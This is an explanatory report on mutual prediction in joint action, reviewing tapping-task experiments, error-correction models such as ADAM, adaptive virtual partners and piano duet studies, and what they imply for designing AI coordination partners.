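# Mutual prediction between people and AI partners: what research on joint action shows it requires

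## What are joint action and mutual prediction?

In joint action, two or more individuals coordinate their behaviour in space and time to change something in the world. Examples include two people carrying a sofa down a staircase, a couple dancing and two pianists playing a duet. Sebanz, Bekkering and Knoblich (2006) offered this working definition in *Joint action*, when cognitive science mostly studied people one at a time. Butterfill (2017) notes that philosophers tend to use a more demanding notion, intentional shared agency, while researchers on coordination use the broader and simpler one.

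The broad notion of joint action is convenient for thinking about artificial partners because it doesn't require deciding whether a machine has intentions. Applying it to a machine does stretch it a little, since the original wording includes "social interaction". Pilarski's *Re-thinking How Humans Collaborate with Intelligent Machines* still applies it to people and the robotic limbs they control.

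People acting side by side are acting jointly only if at least one person's success depends on the other. Two people who each aim at the same target, with neither affecting the other's success, have no reason to predict each other. *Computational joint action* (2024) models pairs of players mathematically. In its model, predicting the partner's next action becomes crucial once a player's own cost function depends on both players' actions.

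In a piano duet, certain notes in the two parts have to sound together. A pianist must start moving a finger before the partner's note has sounded, so each needs some idea of when the other will play. Mutual prediction means that each partner anticipates the other's next action and adjusts to it, while the other does the same. A pianist who plays along with a recording can anticipate it, but the recording never adjusts. With a live partner, every adjustment changes what the other person is trying to predict. If one pianist slows down to let the other catch up, and the other speeds up at the same moment, the one who was behind ends up ahead and they are still not together.

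Mutual influence does not have to be equal. *Interpersonal predictive coding in piano duets* (Zhang, Yu and Liang, 2026) reviews a study of drum ensembles in which players influenced each other, but unequally. In simulations, this pattern could outperform both equal influence and a single fixed leader, though Zhang, Yu and Liang warn against assuming that all piano duets work this way.

### Reacting, anticipating and adapting

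Reacting means perceiving an event and then responding to it, which is too slow for a duet. *The ADaptation and Anticipation Model (ADAM) of sensorimotor synchronization* (van der Steen and Keller, 2013) reports that trained ensemble musicians typically play notes meant to be simultaneous within 30 to 50 milliseconds of each other. The fastest reactions to a sound take about 100 milliseconds and the average is around 160, so a pianist who waited to hear each chord before joining in would always be late.

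Anticipating means starting an action early, based on an expectation, so that it coincides with an event. Adapting means changing what one does next because of the partner. The two overlap in practice. If a pianist notices that she came in 30 milliseconds late and shortens the next interval a little, she has adapted. Van der Steen and Keller would class this correction as reactive, since it responds to an error already made. But she is still anticipating, because she plays the next note without waiting to hear her partner's. Adaptation can also be based on an expectation, as when she slows down because she expects her partner to linger at the end of a phrase.

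Small timing errors therefore rule out pure reaction, but they don't show how much a pianist predicts about her partner in particular. She could also stay close to her partner most of the time by keeping a steady tempo of her own and adjusting it slightly after each error.

Much of the evidence on this comes from a simple experiment called the tapping task. A person taps a finger in time with a series of tones, and the experimenter measures the asynchrony, which is the time between each tap and the tone it should coincide with. The tones may come from a metronome, another person's taps, or a virtual partner, which is a program that shifts its tones in response to the taps by an amount the experimenter sets.

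### A minimal architecture

Sebanz and colleagues thought that successful joint action depends on being able to share representations with a partner, predict the partner's actions, and combine the predicted effects of both people's actions. In *A minimal architecture for joint action*, Vesper, Butterfill and colleagues (2010) asked how much of this is necessary. Sebanz and Knoblich worked on both papers, so the second is partly a revision of the first.

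Vesper and colleagues give the example of a person lifting a two-handled picnic basket with somebody else. She represents the goal, getting the basket into the car, and her own task, raising one handle. The only difference from lifting a basket alone is that she realises her own task will not be enough. They write this as ME + X, where X may be another agent or some other force.

Two processes, monitoring and prediction, work on these representations. Monitoring checks whether things are going as they should. Expert duet partners need to monitor the music as a whole, and perhaps their own playing, but not necessarily each other's; a teacher playing with a pupil will probably monitor the pupil too. Prediction supplies expectations about the immediate future, such as when the next note will come. The architecture also includes what Vesper and colleagues call coordination smoothers, ways of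 behaving or using objects that reliably make coordination easier. For example, a person can move less variably or exaggerate a movement. The basket may also help, because its two handles indicate where each person should stand. Smoothers matter most when a person knows little about the other's part.

Surprisingly, the architecture does not require the person to represent her partner's task, and in the simplest cases she need not even think of the partner as an agent with intentions. Vesper and colleagues give the example of a tango, where the follower can manage by representing only her own steps and the goal of moving together without losing contact. They also discuss chimpanzees that obtained food by pulling on the two ends of a rope at about the same time. A chimpanzee could have succeeded by waiting to pull until the rope went tense, with no idea of what the other animal was supposed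 to do.

This is an argument about what is possible. The tango example is not an experiment, and the chimpanzees may have understood more than the explanation requires. Vesper and colleagues accept that better evidence would come from agents who achieve a goal together without any information about each other's tasks. They also stress that representing a partner's task is usually very useful, and that adults tend to do it even when it hurts their own performance. The architecture describes the minimum that joint action requires, and most pairs of people probably do much more.

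Vesper and colleagues' account is also only an outline. Pesquita, Whitwell and Enns (2017), in *Predictive joint-action model*, object that it lists requirements in broad terms without specifying how a mind might meet them. Vesper and colleagues concede that it makes no precise predictions about joint actions that involve long-term planning.

### How much an agent can know about its partner

A partner model is whatever an agent represents about its partner and uses to choose its own action. The model can contain almost nothing or a great deal. The ordering below is original to this report, and later sections use it.

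| Partner model | What the agent uses | Example from a duet |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only the last event | The last chord was ragged, so the pianist shifts the next one |
| Extrapolation | The pattern in the partner's recent behaviour | The partner has been slowing down for four beats, so the next beat will come later still |
| Task or goal | What the partner has to do or wants to achieve | The score gives the partner a long rest and then an entry on the third beat |
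| Abilities and strategy | What the partner can do and tends to do | This partner always stretches the ends of phrases |
| Expectations | What the partner expects of the agent | The partner expects a nod before the entry and will wait for it |

ADAM, van der Steen and Keller's computer model, covers the two lowest rows. One component corrects for the latest asynchrony, and another fits a curve to the preceding intervals to predict when the next tap will fall. Neither contains any information about why the person is tapping.

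Knowing the task lets people predict further ahead. Sebanz and colleagues use the example of a pedestrian who sees a red traffic light and can predict that cars will stop, without watching any particular car slow down. They also describe an experiment on abilities, in which pairs lifted wooden planks from a conveyor belt, touching only the ends. As the planks got longer, people switched from lifting alone to lifting together, and pairs with longer arms on average switched at a greater length. Evidently they took account of their partner's reach as well as their own. *Meaningful Long-Term Thought Partnerships of Minds and Machines*, by Collins, Wong and colleagues, gives an example from the top of the scale, in which a mentor who wants to help a junior colleague without embarrassing them has to consider what the colleague will think the help implies. Collins and colleagues add that current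 computational models do not easily explain how people manage this nested reasoning with limited time and memory.

The scale orders partner models by how much they contain, not by how well they work. A higher row does not include the rows below it. For example, a pianist may know the score by heart but have no idea how fast a new partner will play it.

Tapping needs very little of this. Overcooked, a cooking video game that researchers use to test AI partners, gives players more opportunity to use what the upper rows describe. Two players each control a cook in a small shared kitchen, where they fetch ingredients, cook them and serve the dishes for a shared score. The cooks can block each other's way or duplicate each other's work, so each player benefits from knowing which job the other has taken on and which route they will use.

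### Internal models or coupling?

Researchers disagree about how people anticipate a partner's actions. Some explain it with internal models. In this theory, when the brain issues a command to move, it also sends a copy to a forward model, which predicts the result of the movement before sensory feedback arrives. Comparing the prediction with the actual result then helps to correct the next movement. Applied to joint action, the theory is that people can use the same process to predict somebody else's movements. Pesquita and colleagues describe a version for ensemble music in which each player has a model of their own part, a model of the others' parts, and a joint model of how the whole should sound. Players make corrections after hearing a sound that differs from the one they wanted, and can make them in advance when they predict such a difference.

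*Successful coordination emerges from aligned self-predictions in a dynamic motor interaction* (2026) studied pairs who took turns hitting a ball, and used their anticipatory eye movements to measure prediction. Pairs coordinated better when the two people predicted the consequences of their own actions more similarly. This recent result supports the internal-models view, but it concerns each player's predictions about themselves and doesn't show that each had a detailed model of the other.

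The other camp thinks that anticipation can arise from coupling, without any explicit prediction. Stepp and Turvey (2009), in *On strong anticipation*, use the example of a baseball fielder running to catch a high ball. The fielder might calculate from the ball's speed and angle where it will land. Alternatively, the fielder can run so that the ball's image keeps moving upwards at a constant speed. A fielder who manages this will meet the ball without calculating the landing point. Stepp and Turvey classify anticipation by its source rather than its accuracy. They call it "weak" if it relies on a model and "strong" if it arises from the lawful behaviour of the whole system, here the fielder and the ball together.

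Their mathematical case involves two systems, a driver *x* and a follower *y*:

dx/dt = f(x)

dy/dt = f(y) + k[x(t) − y(t − τ)]

Here f describes how each system changes when left to itself, k is the strength of the coupling, and τ is a delay. The difference between the driver's present state and the follower's state a time τ earlier pushes the follower. The push vanishes only when y(t − τ) = x(t), which is the same as y(t) = x(t + τ), so the follower is now where the driver will be after a time τ. Physicists have observed this anticipation in pairs of coupled lasers, although no one thinks lasers make forecasts. Stepp and Turvey point out that the follower can anticipate even when its dynamics differ from the driver's, in response to the objection that a follower with the same f effectively contains a model of the driver.

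Roman, Washburn and colleagues (2019), in *Delayed feedback embedded in perception-action coordination cycles results in anticipation behavior*, tested the idea against data from the tapping task. People usually tap slightly before a metronome's tone. They tap earlier when the tones are further apart, and musicians anticipate the tone less than other people do. A single oscillator that received its own activity back after 222 milliseconds reproduced these patterns, with weak feedback for musicians and stronger feedback for non-musicians. Two linked oscillators also reproduced the smaller anticipation of pairs who could hear their taps. Roman and colleagues chose the parameters to fit the data, so the match is weaker evidence than a prediction made beforehand would have been. It still shows that tapping ahead of the beat does not prove that a person is using an internal model.

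Coupling less easily explains how a pianist counts through a long rest and comes in on the right beat, because the partner may provide very little to couple to for several bars. More generally, Vesper and colleagues say that planning, discrete actions and complementary roles are hard to explain through coupling. Van der Steen and Keller suggest that internal models handle timing from one beat to the next and coupling handles regularities over longer stretches, but they say the exact roles are still unclear.

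The dispute is less of an obstacle to building an artificial partner than it sounds. Van der Steen and Keller describe people coordinating both with virtual partners that correct timing errors and with one, a moving hand on a screen, that runs on equations for coupled oscillators.

### What changes when the partner is an AI

An AI partner takes time to sense, compute and respond, and its delays may differ from a person's. Zhang and colleagues cite studies of pianists playing over a network, where delays of roughly 10 to 40 milliseconds could disturb their timing. In *A dual recurrent neural network model of human-like motion for artificial agents*, Knorr, Bremer and colleagues (2025) had people play a mirroring game in virtual reality with the same kind of avatar, controlled by either a person or a neural network. The network moved more slowly than people did. When it followed, it lagged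 further behind than a human follower, though by a more consistent amount. That consistency may help, since a partner can learn to allow for a steady delay more easily than an erratic one.

Many AI systems also have no body. A human duet partner lifts a hand or leans in before an entry, but a program that only produces sound gives no such warning. A partner's appearance also affects the observer, even when the motion is identical. In *The Bodily Appearance of a Virtual Partner*, Pesci, Moreau and colleagues (2025) showed 20 people the same recorded reaching movements as either a human figure or a few connected dots, and found that patterns of brain activity differed between the two throughout the movement.

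If people predict others partly by drawing on their own experience of moving, a machine that moves or plans in an unfamiliar way will be harder to predict. Sahaï, Pacherie and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way*, reviewed evidence that people find it difficult to predict traditional automated systems, and that the difficulty lessens as the machines become more human-like. Those systems were much simpler than today's AI, so the size of the problem may have changed. Collins and colleagues suggest that a system built purely to make up for what people cannot do may become so complex that people struggle to tell when and how to use it, a version of the problem that greater capability would not solve.

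Finally, people bring beliefs about machines into the interaction. Participants in the mirroring game identified their partner correctly about 74 percent of the time, and how much they liked the partner depended on what they believed it was. *Sharing errors with human and non-human agents* (2025) reports that a collaborative goal could override the effect of a partner being non-human, although the "human" and "non-human" partners in that experiment differed only in a cover story and slight visual details. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026) reports that, in several studies where two partners moved the same physical control, people struggled to tell a human partner from an artificial one, even when the program was simple and moved mechanically.

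## How do two partners keep time by correcting errors?

Two people who start tapping at the same tempo will drift apart if neither adjusts, because nobody taps perfectly evenly and the small errors add up. They stay together only if at least one partner corrects for the asynchrony between their taps.

Phase correction shifts the next action by a fraction of the last asynchrony without changing the underlying tempo. Period correction changes the tempo by a fraction of the last asynchrony. In both cases, the fraction is the correction gain. Suppose a pianist is playing a note every 500 milliseconds and hears that she is 40 milliseconds ahead of her partner. If she corrects her phase with a gain of 0.5, she waits 520 milliseconds before the next note and then goes back to 500. If she corrects her period with the same gain, she plays a note every 520 milliseconds until she makes another correction.

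People correct their phase automatically, even when they don't notice the error, though Van der Steen and Keller report that people can deliberately weaken this response to some extent. Period correction takes attention and depends on noticing that the tempo has changed. A study of electrical activity in the brain provides some evidence that these are separate processes. It traced phase correction to areas that handle sound and touch, and period correction to areas further forward that help to plan movement.

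### The equations

The component of ADAM that corrects errors acts as a virtual partner in the tapping task. It sets the time of each new tone with two equations:

tₙ₊₁ = tₙ + Tₙ + (α + β) × Aₙ

Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ + β × Aₙ

Here tₙ is the time of the latest tone, and Tₙ is the program's current period, the interval it would leave before the next tone if it made no correction. The asynchrony, Aₙ, is the time of the person's tap minus the time of the tone, so it is positive when the person taps after the tone. The gains for phase correction and period correction are α and β, respectively. The second equation updates the period, and β also appears in the first because a change of period already affects the next interval.

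If the person taps 40 milliseconds late, the program ADAM delays its next tone to bring it closer to her next tap. She corrects in the opposite direction by shortening her next interval. With both gains set to 0, ADAM is an ordinary metronome.

In experiments, people's own gains usually fall between 0.2 and 0.8, depending on the tempo, task and method of analysis. According to *Joint rushing alters internal timekeeping in non-musicians and musicians* (2022), people use similar mechanisms to correct errors whether they follow a perfectly regular metronome or another person.

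### What happens when both partners correct

The mathematics is simplest when the person and the machine have the same period T, correct only their phase and make no random errors. Let sₙ be the time of the person's tap, a₁ her gain and a₂ the machine's gain. Then:

sₙ₊₁ = sₙ + T − a₁ × Aₙ

tₙ₊₁ = tₙ + T + a₂ × Aₙ

The asynchrony is sₙ − tₙ, so subtracting the second equation from the first gives:

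Aₙ₊₁ = (1 − a₁ − a₂) × Aₙ

Each asynchrony is the previous one multiplied by a fixed number, which depends only on the sum of the two partners' gains, not on how that sum is split between them. The table shows what happens after a person with a gain of 0.5 taps 40 milliseconds late.

| Machine's gain | Multiplier | Next asynchrony | One tap later | Two taps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 20 ms | 10 ms | 5 ms |
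| 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 ms | 0.4 ms | 0.04 ms |
| 1.0 | −0.5 | −20 ms | 10 ms | −5 ms |
| 1.6 | −1.1 | −44 ms | 48 ms | −53 ms |

With a gain of 0, the machine does not correct, and the person halves the error at each tap. With a gain of 0.4, the two of them remove nearly all of it in one tap. With a gain of 1.0, the machine delays its tone by the full 40 milliseconds while the person makes up 20, so she ends up early. That gain would be perfect only if she did not correct at all. With a gain of 1.6, they overshoot by more at each tap and never get back in sync. In general, the error shrinks only if the two gains add up to more than 0 and less than 2.

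The right gain for a machine therefore depends on how much the person corrects. A machine with a gain of 0.8 and a person who corrects by 0.2 would together remove the whole error. If the person also corrected by 0.8, they would turn a 40-millisecond delay into a tap 24 milliseconds too early.

Real partners also make random errors. *Optimal feedback correction in string quartet synchronization* (2014) applies the same rule to string quartets, with a random term added to each interval. These errors make the best total slightly less than 1. Some come from the person's internal sense of time, and others come from the finger, which takes longer to move on some taps than on others. A slow finger movement delays one tap but not the next, so a pair that corrects fully for that tap is correcting an error that would have disappeared anyway.

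### Two people tapping together

In a 2010 experiment that van der Steen and Keller describe, Konvalinka and colleagues asked pairs of people to tap along to a given beat and maintain it, at one of three tempos. Sixteen pairs took part, and the analysis included 15. There were four conditions: both people heard only a computer metronome, each heard only their own taps, both heard just one person's taps, or each heard the other's taps.

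Konvalinka and colleagues used lagged cross-correlations to find out who was following whom. These measure whether one partner's timing resembles the other's at the same moment (lag 0) or one step earlier (lag 1). When each person heard the other, the correlations were positive at lag 1 and negative at lag 0. If one person left an unusually long interval, the other tended to leave a long interval next. This happened in both directions, so each person was following the other, continuously adjusting by milliseconds.

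Phase correction alone can produce this pattern. Suppose two people both have a period of 500 milliseconds and a gain of 0.5, and one of them accidentally leaves an interval of 520 milliseconds. She is now 20 milliseconds late, so she shortens her next interval to 490 while her partner lengthens his to 510, and they are together again. His long interval comes one step after hers, which gives a positive correlation at lag 1. It also coincides with her short one, which gives a negative correlation at lag 0. The correlations are good evidence that both people adapted, but they don't show that either predicted what the other would do.

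Pairs who could hear each other synchronised as well as people did with the computer, even though a person taps much less regularly than a metronome. People did worse when their partner was irregular and could not hear them. The equation above suggests why. With a metronome, the person must do all the correcting, but only for their own errors. A human partner adds errors but also helps to correct them, unless the partner cannot hear the person, who must then correct for both people's errors alone.

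However, partners can stay together and still drift from the original tempo. *The Groove Enhancement Machine (GEM)* (2022), which introduces an adaptive metronome for groups, notes that Konvalinka's participants were worst at maintaining the original tempo when they could hear each other. It adds that this may depend on musical training, since in a later study musicians performed well while hearing a partner and non-musicians got worse.

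Partners may also take on each other's timing errors instead of correcting them. Van der Steen and Keller describe an experiment by Nowicki and colleagues in which pairs of musicians took turns tapping in time with a series of tones. The two musicians' errors tended to go in the same direction, as if each was picking up the other's timing. If they had been compensating for each other, a late tap from one would have led to an early tap from the other. The effect appeared when both people's taps made a sound. Nowicki and colleagues concluded that assimilation describes mutual adaptation better than compensation does, at least when people alternate.

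Some pairs behave differently from Konvalinka's. In *Transient brain networks underlying interpersonal strategies during synchronized action*, Heggli, Konvalinka and colleagues list three strategies that pairs of tappers use: mutual adaptation, leading–following and leading–leading. In leading–leading, each person keeps to their own beat and adjusts little to the other. Both correction gains are fairly high in mutual adaptation, and one is close to 0 in leading–following. In leading–leading both are close to 0, so errors last for a long time and the pair relies on both people being steady.

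Heggli and colleagues had also modelled these strategies in 2019, using four oscillators, two for each person. One represents how the person perceives the beat and the other her own tapping. Links connect the oscillators within each person and between the two people. The model produces mutual following when the links between people are stronger than the links within each person, and leading–leading when the links between people are weak. It separates how strongly a person is affected by her partner from how firmly her perception is tied to her own tapping, which a single correction gain combines. Neither requires her to know anything about what her partner intends.

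### Virtual partners that adapt

When two people tap together, the experimenter can't set either person's gain. Repp and Keller (2008), in *Sensorimotor synchronization with adaptively timed sequences*, replaced one person with a program whose gain they could set. Six musically trained people, including Repp, tapped along with sequences of 40 tones that started 500 milliseconds apart. In the first experiment, the program corrected only its phase, with a gain that varied between 0 and 1 from one sequence to the next.

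The participants stayed in time with the program at every setting, but the asynchronies varied least when its gain was about 0.44. Repp and Keller then simulated the experiment to estimate how the participants were correcting errors. The simulations fitted best when the simulated people kept a constant gain of about 0.4, however much the program adapted. The two gains add up to a little under 0.9, slightly below 1, as the theory predicts.

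It would be difficult for a machine to measure each person's gain before choosing its own. Repp and Keller estimated each participant's gain in three ways and found little agreement. For one person, the three estimates were 0.99, 0.40 and 0.44.

The machine may not need an estimate of the person's gain. In the simulations, when the program's gain was about 0.42, variability was almost the same whether the person's gain was 0.3 or 0.6. The two gains then added up to about 0.72 or 1.02, both close to the best total. So a fixed, moderate gain works for most of the people a machine is likely to work with, as long as they also correct by a moderate amount.

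People don't always do so. In another experiment, Repp and Keller gave the program a negative gain, so that it moved each tone away from the person's next tap. If the program has a gain of −0.8 and the person keeps hers at 0.5, an error of 40 milliseconds grows to 52 and then to 68. All six participants still stayed with the program, although their timing became more variable. The simulations suggested that they raised their own gain substantially, perhaps to 1 or more, and sometimes corrected their period as well. People therefore seem to leave their gain alone with a cooperative partner and increase it when they have to, though not necessarily consciously.

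A person's gain may also depend on who or what is leading. *Cross-feedback with Partner Contributes to Performance Accuracy in Finger-tapping Rhythm Synchronization* (2019) reports that two followers corrected more strongly towards a human leader than towards a metronome. The two conditions aren't fully comparable, because the analysis allowed for period correction only with the human leaders, whose tempo changed. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about setting a machine's gain from measurements of people tapping along with a metronome.

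Fairhurst, Janata and Keller (2013), in *Being and feeling in sync with an adaptive virtual partner*, had 16 people tap with a similar program while in a brain scanner. The program's gain was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Compared with a gain of 0, where the program did not adapt, people kept time better at 0.25 and 0.5 and worse at 0.75 and 1. The two experiments agree fairly well, and van der Steen and Keller put the best gain between 0.3 and 0.5.

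When the partner was easier to synchronise with, regions along the midline of the brain were active together with areas that prepare movements. Fairhurst and colleagues connect this with the social and emotional side of cooperation. When the partner was overly adaptive, right prefrontal areas associated with deliberate control were more active. This fits the idea that an over-adaptive partner takes more effort to synchronise with, though brain activity cannot show exactly what people were doing differently. They may have been correcting their phase more strongly or starting to correct their period.

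The first equation helps explain why a partner that adapts more can be harder to work with. With a phase gain of 1 and no period correction, the next tone always comes exactly one period after the person's last tap. The intervals between the tones then copy the intervals between her taps, one step later, so the machine no longer provides an independent beat that she could use to steady herself. If she accidentally leaves 520 milliseconds between taps, she hears the same interval on the next beat, just as she is trying to correct the mistake.

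The conditions in these experiments were unusually simple, because Repp and Keller's program made no random errors and their participants were all musically trained. Repp and Keller saw the work as preparation for studying pairs of people, who are harder to predict.

### Who holds the tempo?

A program that corrects only its phase can be pulled slightly off tempo, but its underlying period never changes. Period correction removes this safeguard. Suppose a program has a period gain of 0.5 and the person consistently taps 10 milliseconds late. The program's period then grows by 5 milliseconds on every beat. After 20 beats, it would have risen from 500 to 600 milliseconds, although the two would never have been more than 10 milliseconds apart.

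Something like this happened in Repp and Keller's third experiment, where the program corrected its period. Four of the six participants took responsibility for the tempo by tapping steadily and letting the program follow them, though they still corrected their own phase with an estimated gain of about 0.3. The other two let the tempo drift a long way, usually getting slower, perhaps because nobody had explained the instruction to them clearly enough. They stayed well synchronised with the program throughout, so an experimenter who looked only at asynchronies would have missed the drift. Repp and Keller left these two out of the analysis of the later experiments.

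Two people can also drift. In *Paired Synchronous Rhythmic Finger Tapping without an External Timing Cue* (2017), participants heard a metronome for 10 seconds and then tried to keep tapping at the same tempo for 190 seconds, either alone or with a partner they could hear but not see. People who tapped alone wandered around the original tempo, while pairs gradually sped up. The simple two-partner model does not explain this, because if both people have the same gain, one speeds up by exactly as much as the other slows down, and their average tempo stays the same. One possible explanation the paper considers is that one partner leads the other into speeding up.

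An obvious remedy is to have one partner hold the tempo. *Leading the follower*, a follow-up to the brain-scanning experiment, starts from the observation that people generally find it easier to interact with somebody who adapts, but many joint tasks, including musical performance, go better when it's clear who leads and who follows. A machine's best gain therefore depends on its role as well as on the person. A practice partner for somebody learning to keep a steady beat should probably not correct its period at all, because doing so would make it follow the learner's mistakes. A program that accompanies a soloist, however, has to let her change the tempo.

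### An adaptive metronome for groups

*The Groove Enhancement Machine (GEM)* extends the method from one person to four. The metronome uses the same phase correction rule but responds to the group's average asynchrony and always returns to a period of 500 milliseconds. The first of its five experiments repeated Fairhurst's with 15 people tapping alone. Gains of 0.25 and 0.5 reduced the variability of their asynchronies by about 8 and 7 milliseconds compared with an ordinary metronome, and higher gains gave no improvement.

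Groups benefited too, and how much they could hear made a considerable difference:

| What group members heard | Gain of 0.35 | Gain of 0.7 | Gain of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metronome only | 6 ms less variable | 4 ms less variable | No significant change |
| Metronome and their own taps | 6 ms less variable | 7 ms less variable | 5 ms less variable |
| Metronome and everyone's taps | 14 ms less variable | 13 ms less variable | 13 ms less variable |

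The figures compare each gain with an ordinary metronome under the same hearing condition. The metronome helped most when everyone could hear everyone, but overall variability was lowest when people heard only themselves and the metronome. All the taps sounded the same, so four people's taps may have masked each other or been distracting.

These results complicate the idea that a gain above 0.5 is too high. People who could hear their own taps coped well with more adaptive metronomes, both alone and in groups. A highly adaptive partner may be difficult partly because the person can't tell whether she caused an asynchrony. Among people who tapped alone and could not hear their taps, a gain of 0.5 improved their timing but reduced their enjoyment of the task. Ratings of enjoyment included how far people felt "in the groove", how synchronised they felt and whether they wanted to continue.

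The benefit did not depend on musical experience. The researchers divided people and groups into halves by musical sophistication, and both halves improved with a moderately adaptive metronome. The same few settings helped people with quite different abilities, so the metronome did not need a separate model of each person.

This kind of metronome can correct only some of a group's errors, though. Suppose two people tap 40 milliseconds early and two tap 40 milliseconds late. Their average asynchrony is 0, so the metronome does not adjust, even though the two pairs are 80 milliseconds apart. More generally, if all four people have the same gain and correct only towards the metronome, its adjustments can remove an error they share but cannot bring them closer to each other, so they have to do that themselves. An artificial partner in a real ensemble would have the same limitation if it treated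 several people as one average person.

### When the tempo changes

At a steady tempo, then, partners can stay together with almost no model of each other. Even period correction adds only a rough record of the person's recent tempo, which the program stores in Tₙ.

Correcting phase alone is not enough when the tempo changes systematically. Suppose a singer slows from 500 to 550 milliseconds per beat and stays there without adjusting to her accompanist, a program that corrects only its phase, with a gain of 0.4. The program's own beat stays at 500 milliseconds, so it has to add 50 milliseconds to every beat to match her tempo. It does so only in response to an error, and the error has to be 125 milliseconds, because 0.4 × 125 = 50. The program therefore ends up playing 125 milliseconds ahead of her on every beat.

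With period correction, the program would settle into the new tempo and the error would disappear. But Repp and Keller suggest that, except in extreme cases, ensemble musicians may avoid period correction when a leader stretches the tempo for expression, because the whole ensemble could drift. Without it, they would have to accept some lag or find another way to follow.

Period correction also falls short while the tempo is changing. If the singer makes every interval 10 milliseconds longer than the last, the program's period has to grow by 10 milliseconds per beat. With a period gain of 0.4, it grows that much only if the program is off by 25 milliseconds at every beat. If she slows three times as quickly, the error is 75 milliseconds, which is more than trained ensemble musicians usually allow between notes that should sound together. A higher gain would reduce this error, but the program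 would also respond more to the singer's accidental errors and be more likely to overshoot. An accompanist can avoid these problems and still reduce the error by extrapolating from the singer's recent intervals, as ADAM's other component does.

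## What do people predict when they act together?

To stay with a partner who is slowing down, a pianist has to start each movement before she can know exactly how long the partner will wait, because reacting to each note is too slow. Zhang and colleagues add that correcting an error takes even longer. The pianist must hear her partner's note, register that it was early or late, and then change a movement. By then she may already be preparing her next note, so the correction can come too late.

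The delay matters most when the tempo is changing, because the last interval then predicts the next one poorly. People might instead base their timing on the recent trend, the score, the partner's goal, or how they would act in the partner's place.

### Extending a trend

Van der Steen and Keller's ADAM uses the trend. It fits a straight line to the intervals between the person's most recent taps and extends the line by one step:

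Iₙ₊₁ = a + b × (n + 1)

Here Iₙ₊₁ is the predicted next interval, a is the line's intercept, and b is its slope, which is how much the intervals have been growing or shrinking with each tap. The predicted time of the next tap is the time of the last tap plus the predicted interval.

Suppose a singer leaves intervals of 500, 520 and 540 milliseconds between beats. Each interval is 20 milliseconds longer than the last, so ADAM predicts that the next will be 560 milliseconds. A partner who copied the singer's last interval would wait only 540 milliseconds and come in 20 milliseconds early. If the singer kept slowing at the same rate and the partner kept copying without correcting the error, the partner would be 40 milliseconds early on the next beat and 60 on the one after.

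Two intervals are enough to fit a line, but ADAM uses at least three because people's timing is irregular. With only two, a single accidentally long interval would look like a change of tempo. Using more intervals averages out the irregularities but makes ADAM slower to respond when the trend changes. Any method that extends a recent trend will make errors when that trend stops or reverses. If the singer settles at 540 milliseconds, ADAM still predicts 560 and comes in 20 milliseconds late. People seem to make similar errors. Van der Steen and Keller report that they overshoot and undershoot when a sequence alternates between speeding up and slowing down, as they would if they were extending the recent trend.

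A fitted line also can't predict when a change will start. ADAM can predict further slowing only after the singer has begun to slow down, whereas a pianist who knows the song may expect her to slow down at the end of the verse. For expressive music, van der Steen and Keller suggest giving ADAM a template of the tempo changes in advance.

### Predicting and tracking

Lagged cross-correlations can also show whether somebody tapping along with tones anticipates a change of tempo. Her intervals correlate strongly with those of the tones at lag 0 if she predicts well, and at lag 1 if she copies what she has just heard. The prediction/tracking ratio is the lag-0 correlation divided by the lag-1 correlation. For example, correlations of 0.9 at lag 0 and 0.75 at lag 1 give a ratio of 1.2. A ratio above 1 means she mainly predicts, and a ratio below 1 means she mainly tracks, although people can do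 some of both. By this measure, Konvalinka's pairs of tappers were tracking each other.

Pecenka, Engel and Keller (2013), in *Neural correlates of auditory temporal predictions during sensorimotor synchronization*, report that about two-thirds of the people in two earlier experiments mainly predicted when sounds would come. Most of the participants were amateur musicians. Those who predicted more kept time better, and in a third experiment, people's tendency to predict also affected how well they tapped with a partner. The tendency was stronger in people with more musical experience and in those who said they often took other performers' perspectives.

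Pecenka and colleagues asked 18 musicians to tap along with tones that gradually sped up and slowed down while watching a series of unfamiliar objects. In the harder conditions, the musicians also had to compare each object with the previous one or the one before that. They predicted the tempo less as the memory task became more demanding. Predicting a tempo change therefore seems to need working memory, unlike phase correction, which is automatic. A person who is busy with something else will probably follow her partner more and anticipate less.

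The ratio shows that a person anticipated a change but not how she did it. She may have extended a trend or recognised a familiar pattern. She could not have used a partner's habits or intentions, because a computer produced the tones in these experiments.

### Imagining oneself in the partner's place

One way to predict a partner is to imagine playing the partner's part. In *Pianists duet better when they play with themselves*, Keller, Knoblich and Repp (2007) proposed that musicians simulate each other's actions, at first based on how they would perform the part themselves. If so, a pianist should find it easiest to play with a recording of herself.

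To test this, Keller and colleagues had pianists record one part of several duets. Months later, the pianists played the other part along with their own recordings and with other people's, and they synchronised better with their own. They could also recognise their own recordings, and those who were better at this tended to synchronise better with themselves. Keller and colleagues suggest that simulating the action may underlie both abilities.

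The recordings could not adapt, so mutual correction does not explain the advantage. The pianists' habits might explain it. A pianist who always lingers at the ends of phrases will probably do so in both parts. Her second performance would then fit her first fairly well even if she played as she usually does and predicted nothing. Distinctive habits could also make her recordings easier to recognise.

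Similarity also helps live partners coordinate. Loehr and Palmer (2011), in *Temporal coordination between performing musicians*, found that pianists who preferred similar tempos when playing alone synchronised better in duets. These pairs also adapted to each other's timing rather than just playing at the same speed.

### Does it help to learn the partner's part?

Musicians can learn what a partner has to play without learning how that partner plays it. Ragert, Schroeder and Keller (2013) separated these two kinds of knowledge in *Knowing too little or too much*. They formed 20 pairs from 20 skilled pianists, each of whom played in two pairs. The partners had never played together. Two weeks before each session, every pianist received music for two obscure nineteenth-century duets. They practised both parts of one duet but received only their own part of the other.

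Each pair then recorded both duets six times, without having rehearsed together. The pianists sat facing away from each other and listened through headphones. Ragert and colleagues measured how far out of sync their notes were and tracked their head and upper-body movements. They measured how closely the two pianists' movements were related using mutual information, which is how much knowing one person's movement reduces uncertainty about the other's. It is zero if the movements are unrelated.

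Practising the partner's part had opposite effects on the two measures:

| Measure | Practised both parts | Practised own part only |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of asynchronies | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Variability of asynchronies | Higher, but fell over the six recordings | Lower, and also fell |
| Coordination of head and body | High from the first recording | Low at first, then rose |

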